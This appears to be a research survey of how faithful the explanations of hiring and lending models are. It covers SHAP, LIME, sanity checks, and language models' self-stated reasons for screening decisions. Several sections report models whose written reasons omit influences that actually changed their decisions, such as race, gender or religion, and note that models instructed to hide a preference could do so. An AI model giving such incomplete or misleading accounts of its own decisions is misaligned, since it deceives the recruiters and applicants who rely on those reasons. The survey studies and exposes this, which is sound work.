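Each of Omar's explanations is correct by its own definition, but none shows that he needs both items. Even the statement "With a strong reference and a passed test, you would have scored 100" would be true of a model that gives 50 points for each item. The table compares the original rule with two others. The Shapley values use the baseline applicant who has both items.

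| Rule | Omar's score with a strong reference only | Shapley values | LIME slopes, equal weights | LIME slopes, weight × 0.25 per change | Smallest change that reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for having both | 0 | −50, −50 | 50, 50 | 20, 20 | Both |
| 50 for each | 50 | −50, −50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | Both |
| 100 for having either | 100 | −50, −50 | 50, 50 | 80, 80 | Either one |

If Omar spends a month getting a better reference, he will gain 0, 50 or 100 points, depending on the rule. The Shapley values are the same under all three rules, and so are the equally weighted LIME slopes. The LIME slopes that favour nearby versions do differ, but few people would guess that a slope of 20 means "no gain from this alone". The counterfactual distinguishes the third rule from the other two, and scoring all four versions of Omar distinguishes all three.

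### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a similar result for far more realistic models. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A complete method gives shares that add up to the gap between the model's output for the case and its baseline output. In a linear method, if the model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case.

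Suppose someone uses an applicant's attribution for income to decide whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. The theorem implies that no rule for interpreting the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. For example, if a rule gives the answer "raise" at least 90% of the time for every model in which a slightly higher income raises the score, it will also give that answer at least 90% of the time for some model in which a slightly higher income lowers the score.

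The proof uses the requirement that the shares add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline. The shares therefore depend on how the model scores baseline applicants, who may be nothing like the applicant in question. Changing how the model scores dissimilar applicants can give income any chosen share, even if the scores for this applicant and similar ones stay the same. Income can therefore have the same share in a model where it helps the applicant as in one where it hurts them.

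This requires a model flexible enough to bend in that way and a baseline that includes cases some distance from the applicant. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. The inputs must also have more than a few possible values, so the theorem does not cover Omar's model, though the model illustrates it.

Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that the problem is not limited to worst-case models that training might never produce. They showed that, for a certain range of baselines, the attribution has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the curves in a simple family. They also trained small neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. For each case, they moved an input by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded which direction raised the output. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted this direction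 about as well as guessing. LIME and plain slopes did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not all, and no method did much better than guessing on images.

These experiments used small networks and old public datasets, so they don't show how often a commercial hiring tool would mislead people. They do show that it is unsafe to infer, as is common, that a feature has no effect because its attribution is near zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trial eligibility that concluded that criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the results. Omar's attributions are exactly zero against one baseline, yet getting both items would raise his score from 0 to 100.

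*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) extended the negative result to much simpler functions with only one group of correlated inputs. It also proved a positive result for attributions to groups of inputs. In Omar's case, an attribution could effectively state the rule by crediting 100 points to the pair and nothing to either item alone. The difficulty is the number of groups, since twenty inputs form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of all sizes.

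Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model many times to answer that question. In their example, which has ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases where small changes to the inputs matter, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

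### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

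Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. Their datasets included the COMPAS data on criminal defendants and a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on the loan data, possibly because it has 20 inputs, compared with seven in the COMPAS data. It was worse still for a model that classified news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

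On images, agreement between explanation methods depended on whether they scored patches or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP, which ranked patches, had a correlation of about 0.9. The correlation between two methods that scored pixels was almost zero.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

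Explanations can differ and all be correct, as Omar's are. Agreement between them proves little. In the table, the Shapley values and the equally weighted LIME slopes both give the two items equal importance, but a reader still couldn't tell from this whether a reference alone would help. An applicant usually gets only one explanation, without the baseline or weights needed to interpret it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more often, with a setting that controls how much agreement to aim for. This could help if the resulting model is also easier to describe. The paper takes no position on whether the explanations are true, and treats them as one signal to use alongside other checks.

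### Explanations that change with small differences

LIME generates its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same file can produce different slopes. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

Explanations can also differ between two nearly identical applicants. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measure this by adding a little noise to a case and checking how much the explanation changes. They cite an earlier finding by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that explanations can be unstable even when the model is stable. They argue that if similar cases get different explanations, it isn't credible that all the explanations are correct.

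A sudden change in the explanation between similar applicants may reflect a real threshold in the model. It is evidence of a fault only if the model has no such threshold nearby. Suppose the pass mark on Omar's test is 60 and the baseline applicant has both a pass and a strong reference. An applicant with 59 marks and no strong reference gets Shapley values of −50 for the reference and −50 for the test. An applicant with 60 marks and no strong reference gets −100 for the reference and 0 for the test. Both score 0, and both explanations are correct, because the first applicant lacks both a pass and a strong reference, while the second lacks only the reference.

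Requiring explanations to change smoothly can even do harm. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attribution methods whose output changes continuously can give wrong advice near a decision boundary. Applicants who have just missed the cut-off are near that boundary, and they have the most use for advice.

Dai and colleagues mainly studied whether some groups get worse explanations than others. They tested six methods on three datasets and found such differences, more often when the model was complex and non-linear. In their illustration, doctors see accurate explanations for men, which reveal that a model is relying on irrelevant details, but misleading ones for women. The doctors then overrule the model's mistakes about men but accept those about women. Recruiters could do the same with applications, even if the model made the same number of mistakes about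 both groups.

One of their faithfulness tests keeps an explanation's top-ranked inputs fixed, adds noise to the rest and checks whether the prediction changes. An explanation that listed only Omar's reference would pass a version of this test perfectly, because changing his test result alone leaves his score at 0. But Omar would not learn from that explanation that his test result also mattered.

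Dai and colleagues also cite research showing that a provider can manipulate explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

### Sanity checks with randomised models

An explanation of a model should change if the model changes completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether this holds for saliency maps, such as the husky map in Rudin's example. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, destroying what it had learned, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels.

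The maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM barely changed when the model's weights were randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. People find such maps convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason to call something a bird. Plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel, did change, as did maps from GradCAM, a related method.

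The integrated gradients maps still looked like the bird after several rounds of randomisation, but many pixels that had counted for the prediction now counted against it. A person comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed this change.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) qualified these findings in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that if an image contains only one object, a method may highlight that object for both a trained network and a random one, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the model. They built images with two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network to label only one of them. Guided BackProp highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the random one. They concluded that some of the original failures may come from the choice of images, and that the check is too weak to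 show which of two methods is better.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that all methods that leave the network's gradients unmodified did respond to random weights. Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, whose maps change greatly when the weights are random.

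Few employers select people from photographs, but the idea also applies to written reasons. Suppose a tool writes Dana's summary using only her CV and the scoring model's decision to reject her. If the vendor replaced that model with a random one that also rejected her, the tool could still write that she "lacks the depth of experience this role demands". A buyer could ask the vendor to run this test. Failing it would be strong evidence against the tool, but passing would show only that the summary depends on the model in some way.

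### Tests on known rules and on language models

Explanations can also be checked against a model built so that its rules are known. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner*, using a model trained on 100,000 loans from the American lending platform Lending Club. They tested Anchor, a program that looks for conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. For one borrower predicted to default, Anchor's conditions included a loan amount of at least 9.5 on the model's scale. None of the rules the model applied to this borrower included the loan amount, and Chen and colleagues called the explanation wrong. A borrower who believed it might ask for a smaller loan next time without improving their chances.

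This is only one case, and it is less clear than it seems because the loan amount may have mattered by removing an advantage. One of the example rules that Chen and colleagues list favours certain borrowers with loan amounts below 9.2, and a larger loan stops that rule from applying. Rerunning the model with a smaller loan would have shown whether the amount mattered in this way. Chen and colleagues compared Anchor's conditions only with the rules that the model had applied, which can't show the effect of a rule that didn't apply.

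Many newer selection tools use large language models, which have no short list of inputs. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed in two shops' catalogues. Methods that changed the records and reran the model, including one built on LIME, gave much more trustworthy explanations than the models gave of their own answers. These methods were also far more expensive, because every altered record requires another call to the model. Teofili and colleagues cut the cost by up to a factor of ten by using the model's own explanation to choose which changes to try first. Record matching is simpler than judging a career, but a vendor could use the same procedure on CVs.

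### What these methods report correctly

A counterfactual is the easiest explanation to verify, because rerunning the tool once with exactly the stated change will confirm or refute it. Verification takes more reruns if the tool gives the same file different scores, as Talenteria did in Privacy International's test. Even a true counterfactual may describe a change that the applicant can't make.

Shapley values correctly divide the gap between an applicant's score and a stated baseline, provided the software computes them exactly or uses enough samples. They are most informative when the model adds up separate effects and the software treats the inputs as independent. Each share is then the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Dana's shares from the beginning of the report fit the employer's points table under this rule. Suppose the average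 applicant has four and a half years of experience and 21 points on the skills test, half of the applicants hold the certificate and all of them have the degree. Dana then gets −9 for experience, −5 for the certificate, +4 for the test and 0 for the degree.

Even with these exact shares, Dana can't tell what she would gain. The certificate would add 10 points, not 5, and losing the degree would take away 20. But if she also knows the averages, she can divide the 9 points for her missing year and a half of experience by 1.5 to get 6 points a year.

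LIME's slopes are a good guide if its formula closely fits the model over the range of changes the applicant is considering. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the model's plain gradient, where it is well defined, always shows whether a sufficiently small change to an input matters. Applicants are rarely interested in such small changes, partly because some inputs, such as the number of certificates, change only in whole numbers.

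To answer a specific question, running the model directly is usually safest. Three extra runs would let the employer tell Omar that a strong reference or a passed test alone would have left him at 0, but that both together would have given him 100. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, changing each input alone and each pair together takes 210 runs, which requires little computation with a small model.

Somebody has to decide what counts as one change to a CV before its effect can be tested. To find out whether Dana's fourteen-month gap lowered her score, the employer needs a version of her CV without the gap. Whoever writes it must either invent a job to fill those months or change the dates of her real jobs, and the new score will depend partly on that choice.

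## Tests of the reasons language models give when choosing applicants

A language model that screens applications can also write reasons for its decisions, and an employer can paste them into a rejection email. Researchers test these self-explanations by changing the application and seeing what the model does. They can't check them by redoing a calculation, as they could with a Shapley value, because self-explanations don't follow from a formula.

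### How the tests work

Suppose a language model rejects Dana, whose CV has a fourteen-month gap, and writes that she has too little experience. A researcher removes the gap from a copy of her CV and gives the copy to the same model. If the model now invites Dana to interview, and neither explanation mentions the gap, the gap may be an unverbalized influence.

Comparing one pair of CVs proves little, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn against judging faithfulness from a single run and note that even removing a comma can change an answer. Researchers therefore alter many CVs and count how often the decision changes in each direction. Suppose that adding an employment gap to 1,000 CVs changes 100 decisions, 70 from acceptance to rejection and 30 from rejection to acceptance.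 If chance changes are equally common in both directions, about 60 of the 100 changes happened by chance, and the gap caused about 40 rejections. The test shows that the gap affects decisions, but it can't identify which of the 70 applicants were rejected because of it.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that didn't. A researcher can test whether an explanation is incomplete by altering a detail it omits, such as Dana's gap, but has to alter a detail it cites to test whether it is unsound.

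### Race and gender in CV screening

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used real CVs from the IT sector to test whether the reasons models give are incomplete. They varied only the names and pronouns on each CV, to suggest a Black or White candidate, or a man or a woman. The models then decided whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

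With short, simple prompts, these instructions kept gaps in interview rates below 2 percentage points for the four open models Karvonen and Marks tested. They then made the prompts more realistic by naming the employer, for example Meta, and adding text about its culture from its careers page. The racial gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the models and settings, the largest gap was 12 points.

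Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks wondered whether Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but deleting the statements made little difference.

Asking for reasons also affected the decisions, though not reliably. With Meta's text in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote a short chain of thought first, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

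Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasons for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o read the reasons. They found no mention of either in any setting with a clear racial or gender gap. They then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, a model trained to reason before answering, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender for 63 CVs, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

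In one case, the same CV belonged first to Tamika Williams and then to Todd Baker. The model noted that Williams's experience was all in government and the military, but called her core skills transferable and recommended an interview. It counted the same background against Baker and rejected him. Either text would look sensible to a recruiter who saw only one of them. (The two names differ in both race and gender, so this pair can't show which one mattered.)

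Finding no mentions of race or gender in 63 cases is strong evidence that the model rarely mentions them, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Some of the 63 decisions may also have changed by chance, in which case the reasons didn't omit a cause. The prompts had also told the model that race and gender must not affect the decision, which may have made it less likely to mention them. An employer would probably give similar instructions, so the reasons its recruiters read could also leave them out.

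### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

Karvonen and Marks also reduced the gaps by changing the models' internal calculations. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks ran texts about Black and White people through a model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction along which the model represents race. They found a direction for gender the same way.

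While the model reads a CV, the edit moves its activations to a neutral point along both directions:

$$v'=v-\sum_{d}\bigl(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\bigr)\,u_d$$

Here v is the original activation, v′ is the edited one, and u_d is the direction for race or gender, scaled to length 1. ⟨v, u_d⟩ is how far the activation lies along that direction, and b_d is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. For example, if the average is 3 for White candidates and 1 for Black candidates, the midpoint is 2, and the edit moves an activation at either 2.8 or 1.1 to 2 along this direction.

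The edit usually brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5 points. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit also worked when the CVs had no names. In one experiment, Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to these CVs. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The edit removed most of this preference, even though the directions it used came from separate texts that didn't involve these colleges. This suggests that race was at least part of the cause, although the colleges also differ in other ways.

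In the realistic setting, the edit raised the share of candidates Gemma 3 12B invited to interview from 53.5% to 67.0%, so an employer with a fixed number of interviews would need to set a new threshold. Making the edit also requires access to the model's internal workings, which an employer doesn't have if it rents a commercial model. The edit makes the written reasons more complete only by weakening an influence they left out, and it doesn't make the model better at reporting its other influences.

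### Influences the models rarely cite

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that looks for other influences as well. For each type of decision, one language model reads 30 applications and suggests details that might affect the decision. Another writes two versions of each application, one with more of the detail and one with less. The model under test decides on both versions, and a further model checks whether its reasoning cites the detail.

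Arcuschin and colleagues call a detail an "unverbalized bias" if it meets two conditions. First, adding it must change decisions in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain. Second, the reasoning must cite it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

The tests covered seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The hiring test used the CVs from Karvonen and Marks's study, while the loan and university applications were synthetic. The program found 52 unverbalized influences, which changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, averaging 3.4. Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. The table lists six of the influences.

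| Detail that raised acceptance | Decision | Model | Effect (percentage points) | Share of changed decisions that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Formal tone | Loan | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Female name and pronouns | Admission | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Minority religion | Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 12.4% |
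| Good English | Loan | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 1.0% |

In the religion example, two loan applications were identical except for one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and gave the debt-to-income ratio as the reason. It approved the other, from the applicant with the minority religion, on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

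Another pair of applications described a janitor with a reported income of $156,564. The model rejected the version that described him as Caucasian, on the grounds that the income was suspiciously high for a janitor and might indicate fraud. It approved the version that described him as African American, calling the same figure a "strong income level". Both responses are open to argument, and a loan officer might well question that income. But an officer who read only the rejection could not tell that the model had accepted the same income when the application gave a different race.

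The effects are small, and for 17 of the 52, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. These intervals are probably too wide, because the method for calculating them ignores the pairing of the files. The rewritten applications can also differ in unintended ways. An automatic check removed 42% of the suggested details for this reason, but it may have missed others.

To test the program itself, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants. When they told the model to hide this preference, the program detected it in 34 of 40 cases. When they told the model to state it openly, the program correctly excluded all 40 cases.

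### Influences the models do cite

The models cited most of the details that the program tried. Of the 90 it tried for Claude Sonnet 4's hiring decisions, the model cited 65 too often for them to count as unverbalized, 19 had no clear effect, and 6 were unverbalized influences. The program sets some details aside before measuring their effect, so it isn't known how many of the 65 influenced decisions, though some certainly did. In one hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points and the reasoning cited it 79% of the time, but the models rarely cited it in loan decisions. An employer therefore can't assume that a model which reports an influence in one kind of decision will report it in another.

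Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models. It brought up one detail about race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a model can mention a detail without reporting its effect. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes described an applicant's background as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which Arcuschin and colleagues count as citing the detail. If the background did affect the decision, Grok's statement would be false, and arguably worse than not mentioning the background, because it would reassure anyone who checked.

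The mention rates could also understate how often the models cite a factor that changed their decisions. Among Dana's 1,000 invented competitors, adding a gap changed 100 decisions, but only about 40 of them because of the gap. Suppose the reasoning cited the gap in 12 cases, all among those 40. The mention rate would be 12% by Arcuschin and colleagues' measure, but 30% in the cases where the gap mattered. Even then, most of the affected applicants would get reasons that didn't mention the gap.

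### Testing a reason that the model gives

The tests so far examine what the reasons omit. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, instead tested reasons that models gave. The "candidates" in this study are possible answers to quiz questions, not job applicants. When a model said it had rejected an answer because the answer's profile lacked some fact, Rastogi added the fact and asked the model again.

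One question asked which of two films had the director who died later, and offered six films with short profiles. Llama 3.1 8B chose one film and said it had ruled out another, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't change its choice. (The added date wasn't true of the film, but the model's complaint was only that the profile lacked one.)

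The results were mixed. The clearest came from a test in which three small open models each chose among four answers, with about 380 usable cases. In 25 cases, adding the missing fact switched the choice to the rejected answer and adding an irrelevant sentence did not. The reverse happened in 7 cases. This odds ratio of about 3.6 (25/7) is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two additions had the same result in more than 90% of cases, so the missing fact seldom decided the choice alone. The stated reason could still be true in those cases, since the rejected answer may have had other faults.

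The difference wasn't statistically clear when Rastogi tried three other models, or when the original three chose among six answers. The strongest result came from the six-answer test and was unrelated to the reason's content. An irrelevant sentence attracted the model more often when it was in the profile of the answer the model had rejected than in the profile of one the model hadn't mentioned.

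A recruiter who tries this on Dana's CV therefore needs a comparison. If the model's output gives a missing certificate as the reason for rejecting her, and adding one gets her an interview, the certificate may have mattered. The extra line may also have changed the result regardless of what it said. Testing the CV with an unrelated line of the same length instead would help distinguish the two.

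Simply checking the profile shows that some reasons are false. Rastogi found that in about 32% of the rejections that cited a specific fact as missing, the profile already contained it. In hiring, a reviewer could catch such an error by reading the CV.

Errors are harder to catch when an explanation states the facts correctly but misstates their effect on the decision. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) had language models turn SHAP attributions for credit decisions into prose. In a German credit dataset, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, although it sounds like a drawback. The language models sometimes presented such details as reasons for refusing credit. An applicant who believed that explanation might open a checking account and lower her score. Presenting favourable details as reasons for refusal made up 86% of the errors about whether a detail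 helped or hurt. When nothing in the attribution seemed to support a refusal, a model might invent a reason.

### Predicting decisions from the reasons

People may still learn something about a model from reasons that contain omissions and errors. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reasons help an observer predict its other answers. For example, a model is given a description of a young woman in an entry-level research job, predicts whether she will soon leave the company, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar employee who differs in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it.

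Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit with normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

A is the share of guesses that are right, with or without the explanation. The denominator is the largest improvement possible. For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them, so

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{0.8205-0.7250}{1-0.7250}=\frac{0.0955}{0.2750}\approx 34.7\%.$$

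The predictors went from 275 mistakes per 1,000 guesses to about 180. The NSG would be 100% if explanations made the predictions perfect, and negative if explanations made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped on average. The gains ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. None of the tasks involved choosing among applicants, but several used the same sort of information, such as education, age and occupation.

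Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that even a stronger outside model lacks. But the advantage is modest. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families, so explanations that could only be guesses at the original model's reasons provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

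Part of the benefit came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many answers to change. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly expected a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it. Stronger predictors made this mistake less often and gained less. GPT-5 mini, for instance, improved from 77.9% to 83.2%, about half as many points as the weaker predictors. All the predictors were language models, so the study doesn't show how much recruiters would gain.

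Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors guess wrong after reading it, which happened in roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

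The gains were smallest on these moral dilemmas, averaging 6.0%, and some models' explanations were worse than no explanation, with an NSG of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. Hiring decisions may be similar, because they combine ordinary judgements about skills with details, such as gender, that a model has been trained to treat carefully.

### Why good predictions can hide discrimination

A model's reasons can predict most of its decisions and still leave out an unlawful influence, because a small influence changes few decisions. Suppose a hiring model relies mainly on experience and test results and describes exactly how it uses them, but also rejects some applicants only because they took a career break, and never mentions this. If most of those breaks were maternity leave, these rejections could be unlawful discrimination.

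Suppose researchers test the explanations on 1,000 pairs of files that differ in a career break and one other detail. The break changes the decision in 37 pairs, an effect as large as that of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Without the explanations, a predictor gets 725 pairs right, as in the GPT-5.2 example. With the explanations, it could learn everything about the model except the effect of breaks, and get 963 right. The NSG would be (963 − 725)/(1,000 − 725), or about 87%, which is more than twice the highest gain that Mayne and colleagues measured. All 37 applicants would still get a false account of the rejection.

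Every pair in the example involves a career break. In an ordinary test, only some pairs would, so the omission would lower the score even less. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG measures the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

Researchers looked for signs that models hide their use of protected characteristics. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's sex, race or age didn't make highly misleading explanations more common, whereas changing education or occupation did. This suggests that most failures came from difficulty in describing how the main factors affected the predictions. The result is somewhat reassuring about income predictions, but a model can fail to mention sex in the few cases where it matters without noticeably raising the overall rate of highly misleading explanations.

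Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people should treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. A recruiter can evaluate the claim that three years of experience is too little for a job. But she can't evaluate the role of a career break if the explanation omits it, and if she agrees about the experience, she has no reason to look further.

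Researchers have also tried to find hidden influences by looking inside the model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that translate a model's activations into words or labelled features. None helped a predictor judge whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The tools often picked up both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. Training models on thousands of real experiments worked better. The models improved at predicting how a change to the prompt would affect their own answers, including on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training.

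As Karvonen and colleagues note, though, anyone who can use the model can change a CV and see whether the decision changes. An employer that wants to know whether career breaks matter should test CVs with and without them, whatever reasons the model gives. The stated reasons would be more useful if they revealed influences that nobody had thought to test, since those are the most likely to go unnoticed.

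### Results for newer models

Developers have since released newer versions of the commercial models in all these studies. Karvonen and Marks's results come mainly from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the hiring test with some later models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They again found race and gender effects that the reasoning rarely cited, but the effects were smaller, at 3 to 5 points compared with 6 to 12 in the earlier study. Rastogi used small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, including one that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Mayne and colleagues tested the most recent set, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

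It isn't clear that more capable models give more faithful reasons. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size among the Qwen 3 models, but saw no clear trend among commercial ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a much stronger trend when models had to rewrite an input so that their own answer would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The two tests measure different skills, since a model may be able to make an edit that reverses its decision without mentioning that detail when asked for its reasons.

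Newer audits have tested the decisions more widely. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name. The 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Later models either favoured Black-sounding names (Claude Haiku 4.5 did so by 0.70 points) or had no clear gap (GPT-5.4-mini had none by race or gender).

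If a model really has no gap, it has none to leave out of its reasons. But the result for GPT-5.4-mini may not hold in a real hiring system, because Gao and colleagues described each job only by employer, title, place and date. Karvonen and Marks found that models could pass simple tests like this and then show large gaps once the prompt included more about the employer.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, found a less uniform pattern across 29 models and 177 occupations. Models that had completed the final stage of training, which teaches them to follow instructions and social norms, chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. A comparison of ten pairs of models with and without this training showed that it made all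 three effects larger. This fits a suggestion by Arcuschin and colleagues that efforts to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected for race and gender, though overcorrection doesn't explain the penalty for disability.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models and found that stereotypically masculine wording in job advertisements lowered women's scores, while coded exclusionary language lowered those of non-White candidates. An employer therefore can't assume that its model will favour the groups it favoured in the other audits. These three newer audits recorded only decisions or scores, so they don't show whether the models' stated reasons would have revealed these effects.

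## Laboratory experiments with human reviewers

Defenders of post-hoc explanations say that even an explanation that misdescribes a model can help people catch the model's mistakes. Researchers can test this by giving people a series of cases with advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong. One group sees only the advice, and another also sees an explanation. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often each group follows correct and incorrect advice.

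### Why accuracy alone can mislead

Suppose a hiring tool recommends whether to interview each of 1,000 applicants, and 750 of its recommendations are right. Without explanations, recruiters follow 90% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones. They make 750 correct decisions, 675 by following right recommendations and 75 by overruling wrong ones. When the vendor adds written explanations, recruiters follow 94% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones. They now make 755 correct decisions, 705 by following right recommendations and 50 by overruling wrong ones.

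Accuracy has risen from 75% to 75.5%, so the vendor can truthfully advertise that its explanations improve decisions. But the recruiters now accept 200 of the tool's 250 mistakes, up from 175. The written explanations made them more likely to follow the tool's advice and worse at telling good advice from bad.

For yes-or-no decisions, the general rule is

$$A=p\,r+(1-p)(1-w)$$

where A is accuracy, p is the share of advice that is right, r is the share of right advice that people follow, and w is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Overreliance is measured by w. If 75% of the advice is right, a one-point rise in r makes up for a three-point rise in w. If 95% is right, it makes up for a nineteen-point rise. The better the AI, the more easily an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people agree with it.

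The formula also gives every mistake the same weight, even though interviewing a weak applicant wastes an hour of the employer's time and a mistaken rejection may keep an applicant like Dana from getting a job.

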